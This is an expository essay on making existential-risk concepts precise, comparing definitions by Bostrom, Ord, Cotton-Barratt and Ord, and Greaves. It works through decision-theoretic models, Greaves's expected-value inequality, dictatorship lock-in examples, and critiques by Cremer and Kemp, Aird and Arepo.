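# Making existential-risk concepts precise enough to state and compare strategies

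## Why informal terms make existential-risk strategies hard to check

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or destroys most of its potential value. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Extinction is the clearest example, but most writers on the subject also include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. The subject draws on philosophy, economics and decision theory, and much of the work aims to find out which strategies would make a catastrophe less likely.

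The main terms are recent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for threats that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reworded the definition and defended a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord later used "existential security" in his book *The Precipice* (2020) for a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". In *What is existential security*, Aird (2020) reports searching for the phrase a month before the book appeared and finding hardly anyone who used it in that sense.

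A typical piece of advice in this vocabulary is that we should slow dangerous technology until we reach existential security, because that lowers existential risk. Bostrom gave similar advice in 2002, when he recommended that societies hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Many people would agree or disagree with this advice before working out what it asserts. To judge whether it is true, a reader would need to know at least the following.

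- Which outcomes count as existential catastrophes? Everyone includes extinction, but the definitions compete over the rest.
- Where is the world now? Slowing down may be pointless if the dangerous technology is a year away, and sensible if it is fifty years away.
- How does the world move if nobody intervenes? Danger might rise with technology for a while and then fall, or it might go on rising.
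- What does "slow" change: all research, or only the dangerous kind? For a decade, or for good?
- Whose probabilities are these, and on what evidence?
- How good or bad is each outcome? Someone who thinks a safe but stagnant world is a fine result will judge a long delay differently from someone who thinks it a disaster.

The sentence includes none of this. Shovelain and Kristoffersson, of the research group Convergence Analysis, made a more general version of this complaint in 2020, when they called for a formal language of paths and choices.

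Informal terms can cause three problems in existential-risk strategies, each needing a different fix: a term may have no sharp boundary, two people may use it for different things, or it may build in a conclusion that nobody has argued for.

### Vagueness

A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. The classic problem with vague terms is the argument of the heap, which Mahtani (2018) sets out in *Vagueness*. The argument starts with a million grains of sand, which make a heap. "Heap" has no sharp boundary, so removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. It follows that if the grains are removed one at a time until a single grain is left, that grain is still a heap.

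The same step-by-step argument applies to "existential catastrophe". An event that destroys 99% of humanity's potential, meaning what the future could still be worth, surely qualifies. Reducing the loss by a hundredth of a percentage point can't make the difference between a catastrophe and something milder. But applying that premise 9,900 times implies that an event that destroys none of humanity's potential is also an existential catastrophe.

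The vagueness of "low" can make an unsafe world seem secure. If existential security means that risk is low and stays low, and 1% per century counts as low, then a world that holds its risk at 1% per century is secure. Yet Ord calculated that such a world lasts only 100 centuries on average, and its chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000. If the risk instead starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%. Aird adds that a constant risk can also be safe if it is tiny. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, held for a trillion years, comes to roughly 1% in total. The phrase "low and stays low" fits a world that is almost sure to fail about as well as one that will probably last, but a figure for total risk over all time distinguishes them.

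Some vagueness is harmless. In the forum post *How would you define "existential risk?"*, Linch (2021) called Bostrom's definition "more than a bit vague". One participant replied that the exact threshold hardly matters, because few people's estimates would change much if it were 75% of potential lost instead of 99%. That is a guess, but a plausible one. But the threshold would matter for a strategy whose main effect was to reduce losses from 99% to 80%.

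### Ambiguity

A term can be ambiguous even when each of its meanings is perfectly clear. Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which risk stays low for good. Shortly after his book came out, Nathan Alexander Sears used the same phrase for a framework of security policy that puts human survival at its core. Suppose someone argues that governments could adopt existential security within ten years, that existential security means risk stays low for good, and that risk could therefore be low for good within ten years. The first premise may be true of Sears's framework and the second is true of Ord's condition, but no single meaning supports both, so the argument is invalid. Even people who follow Ord vary the meaning slightly. The forum wiki entry *Existential security* describes it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk", which suggests a constant level of risk, whereas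 Ord wanted one that keeps falling.

Ambiguity can also make a dispute about words look like a dispute about facts. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He uses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it requires getting behind the squirrel's back. Once the parties separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

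"Lowers existential risk" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous period of technological development, after which it is completely safe. Going slowly takes 200 years, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. Going fast takes 100 years, but haste raises the annual risk to 0.15%. A researcher who means annual risk would say that slowing down lowers existential risk, while a colleague who means total risk over the whole period would say it doesn't, because the total is about 18% on the slow route and 14% on the fast one. They could keep citing evidence to each other even though they agree on every number and differ only in what they mean by "existential risk".

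Even if the two researchers agreed on their terms, they might still disagree about how much going faster raises the annual risk. That is an empirical question, and more worth discussing than the one about wording. If going twice as fast exactly doubled the annual risk, the two routes would carry the same total risk, and if it more than doubled it, the slow route would be safer overall.

### Hidden assumptions

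Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers lost potential as well as extinction. Humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. Bostrom noted in 2002 that, by his definition, failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so humanity has no chance of avoiding one without technology.

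Suppose someone proposes slowing technological progress to a permanent halt, with a billion people living comfortably until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that future would hold about 10^16 human lives. An opponent objects that the plan guarantees an existential catastrophe. This is correct, but only because Bostrom's definition of the term already includes permanent stagnation. The objection gives no evidence that such a world would be dangerous or bad to live in.

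Bostrom does argue for the assumption. He reasons that mature technology could produce vastly more value, and in 2013 he wrote plainly that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. The assumption becomes hidden when other people use the term without his argument.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* by critics outside the field, objects that Bostrom's 2002 definition sets the bar needlessly high, so that violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser class. Bostrom did place a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade among "endurable" risks, because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. Chalmers points out that what counts as "torture" or "terrorism" has practical consequences because those words imply a judgment, and "existential" has come to work in a similar way. Altruists who follow maxipok give priority to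 whatever counts as existential, so the critics and Bostrom may agree on every historical fact and still disagree about which harms come first.

### States, policies and expected value

The repairs use a few ideas from decision theory. A state is a description of the world at one time, detailed enough for the model in use, and a trajectory is the sequence of states the world passes through. Bostrom illustrates why the difference matters with a rocket in mid-air. Someone who compared only the states would choose to burn just enough fuel to hover, which would keep the rocket where it is for longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. The better course is to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

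Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this kind of reasoning to the claim about slowing down. In their simplest model the state is a single number, the overall level of technology, and that level fixes the hazard rate δ, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is then

S = exp(−∫ δ dt),

where the integral is the area under the hazard curve over all future time. Moving twice as fast through some range of technology halves the time spent there, and so halves what that range adds to the area. If the total area is finite, going faster improves the chance of survival. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary burst of speed changes nothing. Freezing technology at any level where the hazard is above zero makes the area infinite, so in this model a permanent halt is fatal.

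The result assumes that danger comes from the state the world is in, but it may come instead from the transition, the act of developing each new technology. Bostrom pictures humanity drawing inventions from an urn that may contain a black ball, a discovery that is easy to use, hugely destructive and impossible to defend against. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner without making it more likely, though a society that stopped drawing might never reach it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this for the case where each experiment carries a fixed risk. A commenter on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared three cases: faster growth is neutral on the urn picture, helpful in an earlier growth model of Aschenbrenner's, and harmful if Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that unsafe artificial general intelligence gains more from extra computing power than safe systems do. In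 the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive" once any risky technology exists. This is a reason not to stop growth entirely, but slowing it could still reduce risk if the current rate is too high.

An action is something a decision-maker can do in a given state. A policy is a rule saying which action to take in each state. "Slow down until we reach existential security" is an incomplete policy that says to slow down in every insecure state and stop slowing in a secure one. If security requires more advanced technology, slowing everything delays security and so prolongs the slowdown. Slowing only the dangerous technology avoids this problem, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't object to it. They grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering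 of pathogens may well do more for safety than any change in overall speed. They also construct a case in which safeguards improve on a fixed timetable and speeding up the rest of technology cuts the probability of survival to zero.

In most of this literature, probability means a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time because nobody could yet rule it out. A probability in this sense depends on whose evidence is used and when. It also has to allow for mistakes in the analysis. Suppose a calculation gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a fatal error, in which case the disaster's probability is one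 in a hundred. The probability to act on is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Return to the two routes and let survival be worth 100 and catastrophe 0. The slow route survives with probability 0.819 and the fast one with probability 0.861:

- slow: 0.819 × 100 + 0.181 × 0 = 81.9
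- fast: 0.861 × 100 + 0.139 × 0 = 86.1

The fast route has the higher expected value. But if the slower society has more time to settle its disputes and ends up with a future worth 110, the slow route's expected value rises to about 90, which is higher than the fast route's. The fast route would still rank first under maxipok, because maxipok depends only on the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

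A formal version of a slogan is useful if it lets people compare things the slogan didn't distinguish, but people also need to check what it leaves out. The calculation above lets them compare annual risk with total risk, and a safer path with a better end state. It leaves out how anyone would learn the annual figures, and it assumes that the path ends in complete safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their simplest model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Their second model gives a reason, which is that a planner spends more on safety as society grows richer. Whether that reason applies in practice depends on whether real governments behave like the planner.

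## Defining existential catastrophe: extinction, lost potential or lost expected value

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ mainly over disasters that leave survivors. A common test case is a world dictatorship that is impossible, or nearly impossible, to overthrow. Such a regime might last for thousands of years without killing off humanity. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe, and when the catastrophe happens, depends on the definition.

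### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, value this definition's clarity but give a counterexample. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, ash from a supervolcano prevents farming for decades, and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But most of the damage happened when the regime took hold, and after that something was bound to end humanity eventually.

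The philosopher Hilary Greaves finds further problems in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a survey of possible definitions that *The Monist* published in 2024. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the worry. The species doesn't matter in itself either. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and just as capable of wellbeing, nothing terrible would have happened. Living on Earth isn't essential, since people might settle elsewhere. But our extinction should still count even if some unrelated alien civilisation survived. These corrections lead her to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

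Under the corrected definition, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species could evolve. A forum post about Greaves's paper, also called *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a 0.05% chance that a repeat of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs would be an existential catastrophe. This is exp(−1,000/132), the chance that no such species appears in a billion years if one appears every 132 million years on average. The result depends heavily on that average, and would be 61% if the average were two billion years. Bostrom thinks that a replacement is far from certain, especially if the disaster also kills the great apes, and that an intelligent successor might lack whatever else we have reason to value.

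Greaves's main objection is that even the corrected definition is too narrow. It leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level forever, a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, and the dictatorship. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend keeping "extinction risk" for discussions of extinction itself and finding a broader definition for "existential catastrophe".

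### Lost potential

Bostrom's 2013 definition adds a second clause. An existential risk is one that threatens premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable future development. He sorts the possibilities into four classes:

- human extinction before technological maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
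- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but makes poor use of it and can't put this right, for example by handing the world to machines that have no conscious experience;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

If humanity dies out at the end of the universe after making good use of its time, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

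In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because it would destroy that potential. He also doesn't mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment, according to a passage quoted in the post *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

Neither definition requires a sudden or visible disaster. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's view that locking in the present state of civilisation could be an existential catastrophe if the future might otherwise have been far better. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at the time, though the long-term result may be terrible.

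A definition based on potential works well for the supervolcano story, because humanity's potential is lost when the regime takes over. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If this takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we should try to avoid for exactly the same reasons. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary.

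In his book, Ord stipulates that outcomes with "some remote chance of recovery" count as existential catastrophes, and he deliberately leaves the thresholds vague. Convergence Analysis prefers to define existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority of" humanity's potential, so that nobody takes "destruction" to mean total destruction. This makes the intention clearer but doesn't settle whether a 1% or 10% chance of recovery is remote enough.

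### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, so they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where "value" stands for whatever we care about. A slight chance of escape is no longer a problem for the definition, because it gets only a small weight in the expected value. If the dictatorship takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, they count two existential catastrophes, since the takeover destroys most of the expected value and the end of hope destroys most of what remained.

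They also define an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Their leading example is the origin of life, which may have hugely increased the expected value of the planet's future. Escape from the dictatorship would be another. "Existential hope" is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

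This idea is less necessary under Bostrom's definition, which compares humanity with the best it could become, so failing to achieve something wonderful already counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that people think more easily about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on a planet but never did, it seems strange to call the billions of years without life a catastrophe.

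Greaves uses an abstract model to examine how far the two ideas differ. Suppose that the future is worth 100 if humanity settles space, 10 if it survives without doing so and 0 if it goes extinct, and that each of the first two outcomes has a 50% chance. The expected value is 55. Settlement would raise it by 45, or 82%, and failure to settle would lower it by the same amount, so making settlement more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But if settlement is already 99% likely, the expected value is 99.1. Settlement would then raise it by less than 1%, while failure would lower it by about 90%, so failure would still be a catastrophe but settlement would no longer be a eucatastrophe.

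Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe people who try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes as seeking to increase existential hope, in contrast with people who work against specific threats. Greaves finds the connection between robust preparation and existential hope obscure. If the future brings more dangers, robust preparation is a way of reducing existential risk.

### Judging before or after the event

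The 2015 definition uses expected value, but one could instead define existential catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys. Greaves seriously considers this option and calls it an *ex post* definition, because it depends on how things turn out, whereas an *ex ante* definition depends on what one could expect beforehand.

On the *ex post* definition, nobody living under the dictatorship could be certain that the takeover had been an existential catastrophe. If the regime has a 1% chance of falling and humanity would then recover, the takeover is 99% likely to have been one. This uncertainty isn't a serious problem, since people can work to prevent a takeover that is 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe.

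A stranger consequence is that even a trivial event can be an existential catastrophe under the *ex post* definition. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The slight delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent world tyranny. Helping that person caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it was an existential catastrophe by this definition. Greaves thinks this is odd but may be acceptable. It wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping people across roads, because leaving the person on the kerb could just as easily have led to a tyranny.

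We could avoid the odd result by counting only the harm that belongs to the event itself. This works fairly well for a tsunami, whose deaths are part of what we mean by the tsunami, but nearly all of the loss from an existential catastrophe lies in the future that follows, so even extinction would no longer qualify. We could instead require that the event lead to the loss in a reasonably predictable way. But a definition that depends on predictability is already close to an *ex ante* one, so Greaves moves on to expected value.

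### Greaves's inequality

"Loss of a large fraction of expected value" doesn't specify what the fraction is a fraction of, or how large it has to be. Greaves supplies both. In her analysis an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of each complete way the world might go.
- p gives the probability of each of those ways, for a particular person at a particular time.
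- E[V, p] is the expected value of V under those probabilities.
- p_C is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the event that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly, and p_X is what the probabilities become on that supposition.
- α (alpha) is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that 90% would be reasonable, and so would 50%.

The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy, which Greaves takes as the value of humanity's future. So C qualifies as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than α times as much expected value as immediate extinction would.

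Greaves's fraction compares an event's loss with the loss from extinction, so it doesn't depend on where the scale of value starts. Suppose the expected value is 80, extinction is worth 0, and some event lowers the expected value to 3. The event destroys 96% of the value of humanity's future. Now add 1,000 to every outcome, perhaps to include the lives of happy aliens we'll never meet. The event still lowers expected value by 77, which is only 7% of the new total of 1,080. But extinction would still lower it by 80, so Greaves's fraction remains 96%.

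Greaves states openly that her inequality assumes extinction would be very bad, and she notes that some people reject this assumption. They may doubt that it is bad for possible people never to exist, give great priority to preventing suffering, or think that humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. If the future is expected to be worse than extinction, the right side of the inequality is negative, and even an event that changes nothing satisfies it. Greaves says that people who don't think extinction is enormously bad would need a different benchmark.

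### A dictatorship with a 1% escape hatch

Greaves has her own version of the dictatorship with a slight chance of escape. Technology and the structure of the regime make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. She gives no values, so suppose that a free future is worth 100, the dictatorship 2 and extinction 0, and that the expected value before the takeover is 80. Afterwards it is

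0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

The takeover destroys 96% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. If the rebels succeed, expected value rises from 2.98 to 100, and humanity has had an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe.

Suppose the regime then eliminates any chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this a second existential catastrophe if it removes most of the remaining expected value. Whether it does depends on how bad life under the dictatorship is.

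| | Dictatorship worth 2 | Dictatorship worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before the takeover | 80 | 80 |
| After the takeover, with a 1% chance of escape | 2.98 | 1.10 |
| Loss from the takeover | 96% | 99% |
| After the hatch closes | 2 | 0.1 |
| Further loss | 33% | 91% |

If the dictatorship is worth 2, losing the chance of escape removes only a third of the remaining value, because the dictatorship itself provides the rest. The loss is more than half only if the dictatorship is worth less than about 1, and more than 90% only if it is worth less than about 0.11. So the claim that there are two existential catastrophes depends on the dictatorship's value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord never state. They may have had in mind a regime so bad that almost all the remaining value lay in the chance of escape, in which case their claim is right.

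In both columns, closing the hatch removes only about 1 unit of value, while the takeover removes 77 or more. A second catastrophe can therefore qualify as "existential" while doing about a hundredth as much damage as the first, because the fraction lost is measured against a future that has already lost most of its value. Anyone who counted existential catastrophes, or gave them all equal priority, would miss this difference.

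### What "potential" could mean

Greaves uses the same example to test definitions based on potential. Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines potential exactly, and she considers three readings.

Potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. That value was 100 before the takeover and is still 100 afterwards, since the rebels might win. On this reading the takeover destroys no potential, although it destroys 96% of the expected value. Greaves also doubts that futures ever become strictly impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. We could count only realistic possibilities, but then we would have to consider how probable each one is.

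Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because humanity doesn't follow that course in many of the scenarios that worry people. For a world under a dictatorship, the best course presumably includes the dictators giving up power. If we assume that they will, the world's potential is still high, and the dictatorship doesn't count as a catastrophe. The difference between what humanity could achieve and what it probably will achieve matters again once a model includes choices.

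The remaining reading is that potential is expected value. Greaves thinks this is the one that works, and that it makes a definition based on potential equivalent to one based on expected value. She would drop the word from the official definition because it adds only confusion. This is a recommendation about how to use "potential", and people who already use the word may mean something else. Someone who says that humanity still has great potential under the dictatorship may well mean that the best possible future is still great, and would be right.

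### Evidence of a catastrophe and its cause

The inequality requires us to suppose that C happens and adjust the probabilities, and we can do this in more than one way. Greaves shows why the choice matters with a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Then humanity finds out. We call this discovery D.

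The most familiar way of adjusting probabilities makes D an existential catastrophe, although intuitively the catastrophe was the takeover and D only reveals it. *Conditioning* on an event means discarding every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1. Suppose that people initially think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the discovery would justify raising this to 95%. If the regime is permanent, the future is worth 2, and if it isn't, the future is worth 80 on average. The expected value is initially 72.2. Conditioning on D lowers it to 5.9, a loss of 92%, so D counts as an existential catastrophe.

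Greaves prefers *counterfactual imaging*, an operation from causal decision theory. We take the probability of each possibility in which D doesn't happen and move it to the possibilities that would have resulted if D had happened, rather than discarding it. Finding evidence doesn't make a regime permanent, so people now have accurate evidence if the regime was already permanent, and misleading evidence if it could have fallen and still can. The probability of permanence remains 10% and the expected value remains 72.2, so D isn't a catastrophe.

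The two methods disagree in the same way over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, while imaging favours taking both.

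Greaves admits that someone could accept that D is a catastrophe without making worse decisions. Humanity probably has no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely, so nobody would waste money trying to prevent D. Her preference for imaging rests mainly on the intuition that learning of a disaster is different from suffering one.

With imaging, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how it is described. Suppose that, before the takeover, people's evidence gives a 10% chance that any such regime would be permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers the expected value only from 80 to 72.2, which is not an existential catastrophe. Imaging on "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 2, which is. Both descriptions can fit the same historical event, and they differ only in whether they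 include the dictatorship's permanence, which nobody outside the regime knew about.

### Whose probabilities

These calculations use *evidential probabilities*, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each possibility. These probabilities differ between people and change as people learn more. Greaves can't define an existential catastrophe as an event after which someone's evidence supports a much worse future. That definition would exclude extinction, which would leave nobody to have evidence, and a secret lock-in that nobody ever discovered. She therefore needs an operation such as imaging.

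Evidential probabilities also make it hard to classify past events as catastrophes. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and that everyone has known this ever since. In 2023, people's evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change any probabilities. It seems to follow that the takeover was not a catastrophe. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the takeover. She adds that much the same puzzle arises in theories of scientific evidence, which must explain how a long-known fact can support a new theory, and that any solution to that puzzle should also work for past catastrophes.

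Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they have objective probabilities in mind, but don't explain which. Objective chances don't depend on what anyone knows, so we could compare the expected value at two times. In *Secret lock-in*, the chance of recovery collapses when the permanent regime takes over, and the discovery doesn't change it. This comparison gives the intuitive answer without imaging.

It is hard to say what these chances are. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along, and no event ever lowers the expected value. Greaves therefore looks to the chances we use to describe the world at a larger scale. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, even if its atoms obey deterministic laws. In the same sense, President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three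 and even". But biology, psychology and political science all describe the world at a larger scale than physics does, and they may give different chances for the same event. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they don't require choosing a level of description, though she thinks preferring chances would be reasonable.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Greaves tests the expected-value definition with another, deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and have no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, this would destroy as much expected value as extinction, so it would count as an existential catastrophe under this definition even though humanity's future after 2200 was unharmed.

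To set such cases aside, Greaves adds "permanent" to her preferred definition, which becomes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value" of humanity. The forum post about her paper supports the addition because it excludes extinctions after which another intelligent species evolves.

But the word "permanent" caused trouble for Bostrom. If humanity escapes from the dictatorship, the expected value recovers, so the loss seems not to have been permanent. Greaves's discussion suggests a solution. In the cases that concern her, expected welfare is lower across the whole of humanity's possible future. The dictatorship meets this condition when judged at the moment of takeover, since people at every later date can expect to be worse off, even allowing for the 1% chance of escape. The sadist's crime doesn't meet it, because expected welfare after 2200 is unchanged. So the definition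 can handle both cases if "permanent" describes what one could expect at the time, but it has Bostrom's problem if the word describes what actually happens.

### Ambiguity and built-in values

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to all definitions of this kind. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three views: that it would be good for humans to become more than human, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. Few people hold all three views, yet Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable society without much new technology in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

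Definitions in terms of "potential" or "value" look more neutral because they leave those words open, but Cremer and Kemp argue that writers then fill them in with the same ideals. *The Precipice*, for example, treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they object that it doesn't explain why farming brings humanity closer to its potential. They think Bostrom's openness about his values is better in one respect, because readers can see what they might want to reject.

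Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord's strategy is circular. He wants humanity to reach existential security first and then take its time to work out what its potential is, in what he calls the Long Reflection. But people need some idea of that potential before they can tell what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp partly answer this objection by conceding that hardly anyone wants to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might remove many futures that different people would consider good. They expect much less agreement beyond extinction and similar disasters.

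Their other main charge is that the definitions are too ambiguous for a risk assessment that somebody else could repeat, since they leave open how severe the destruction has to be and how likely it is to be permanent. Greaves's inequality partly answers this by combining the two questions into one. With the values used above, a dictatorship with a probability q of being overthrown has an expected value of 2 + 98q. If α is 90%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when q is below about 6%. If α is 50%, the threshold rises to about 39%. Two researchers who agree that a regime has a 20% chance of falling could still classify it differently, but they would know that they disagreed about α. Greaves is content to leave α vague, on the grounds that the concept is vague too, but a risk assessment would have to choose a figure and state it.

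The inequality does not settle the dispute about values. The fair and sustainable society that never develops much new technology is an example. If the expected value beforehand is again 80, someone who thinks this society's future is worth 5 will find a loss of 94%, while someone who thinks it is worth 70 will find a loss of 12.5%. Both can accept Greaves's definition, but only the first will call the outcome an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp are right that moral views decide such cases, although the formula at least shows where those views enter the calculation.

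Cremer and Kemp would have philosophers study whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good, while risk researchers study what makes extinction or a global catastrophe more likely. The researchers wouldn't have to wait for the philosophers to agree. This separation would also discourage the media from misreporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as the chance of human extinction, which they have done repeatedly.

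Greaves doesn't discuss their critique, but she considers purely descriptive definitions, which use no evaluative terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that such a definition might have advantages, since some scientific settings discourage talk of value. Greaves would keep the evaluative concept and use it to choose particular events, such as a lock-in involving AI, for separate and less value-laden study. In practice this comes close to Cremer and Kemp's proposal.

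Greaves also sees no clear advantage to either kind of definition in handling moral disagreement. People who disagree about values can use a descriptive definition to agree on which events are existential catastrophes and then argue about how bad they are, whereas under an evaluative definition they agree that existential catastrophes are very bad and argue about which events qualify. A descriptive definition does seem better for estimating probabilities, though. Two people with opposite moral views can compare their estimates of the chance of extinction, but if each estimates the probability that humanity will lose 90% of its expected value, they may be talking about different events.

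A descriptive definition can still depend on the values of whoever wrote it. Greaves notes that people who replace evaluative language with descriptive language use their own moral and factual beliefs to decide which description picks out the important cases. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation is an example. He points out that it is purely descriptive, since it requires only that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. People with very different values could agree on whether a society had stagnated in this sense, but Cremer and Kemp object to calling that a catastrophe.

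## Ordering the terms: a proposed hierarchy and the error it exposed

Greaves's inequality makes one term exact, but people who work on these risks also talk about global catastrophes, suffering catastrophes, collapse and recovery. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), Aird tried to sort out how such terms relate, after noticing that people used them interchangeably or treated one kind of catastrophe as a subset of another when it isn't.

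Aird's diagrams divide existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", which covers a collapse or dystopia that humanity survives but never escapes. Another circle holds global catastrophes, which he defines loosely, following Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion is global, but one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion isn't. Extinction lies inside both circles. Many global catastrophes would not be existential, and some existential catastrophes would not be global because they would cause no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage.

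The last diagram adds suffering catastrophes, which involve suffering on an astronomical scale and overlap with both other kinds. Suppose a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might say humanity has fulfilled its potential, which would make this a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one. Someone who gives enough priority to suffering would disagree, and Aird warns that his diagram may be wrong for them.

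### Arepo's complaints

The forum author Arepo called Aird's post helpful but thought the need for it was a bad sign. In October 2022 he began a series of posts on how much value a catastrophe short of extinction would destroy, and complained that partly overlapping circles imply no formal relations between the terms. This is a little unfair, since "every extinction is an existential catastrophe" is a formal relation and the diagrams show it. But the diagrams can show only inclusion and overlap, not how much a global catastrophe raises the chance of an existential one. Aird points out that even the sizes of the regions mean nothing.

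Arepo also objected to the terms themselves. An existential catastrophe may have little to do with existence. A civilisation can suffer one by being much less happy than it could have been or, like the stagnant society in Bostrom's definition, by living happily on Earth until the Sun dies. The term would therefore also apply if everyone came to believe that there is no need to fill the universe with happy people. Arepo thinks this belief is mistaken, but he doesn't want the question settled by definition. He would rather ask separately how many people there will be and how well their lives will go.

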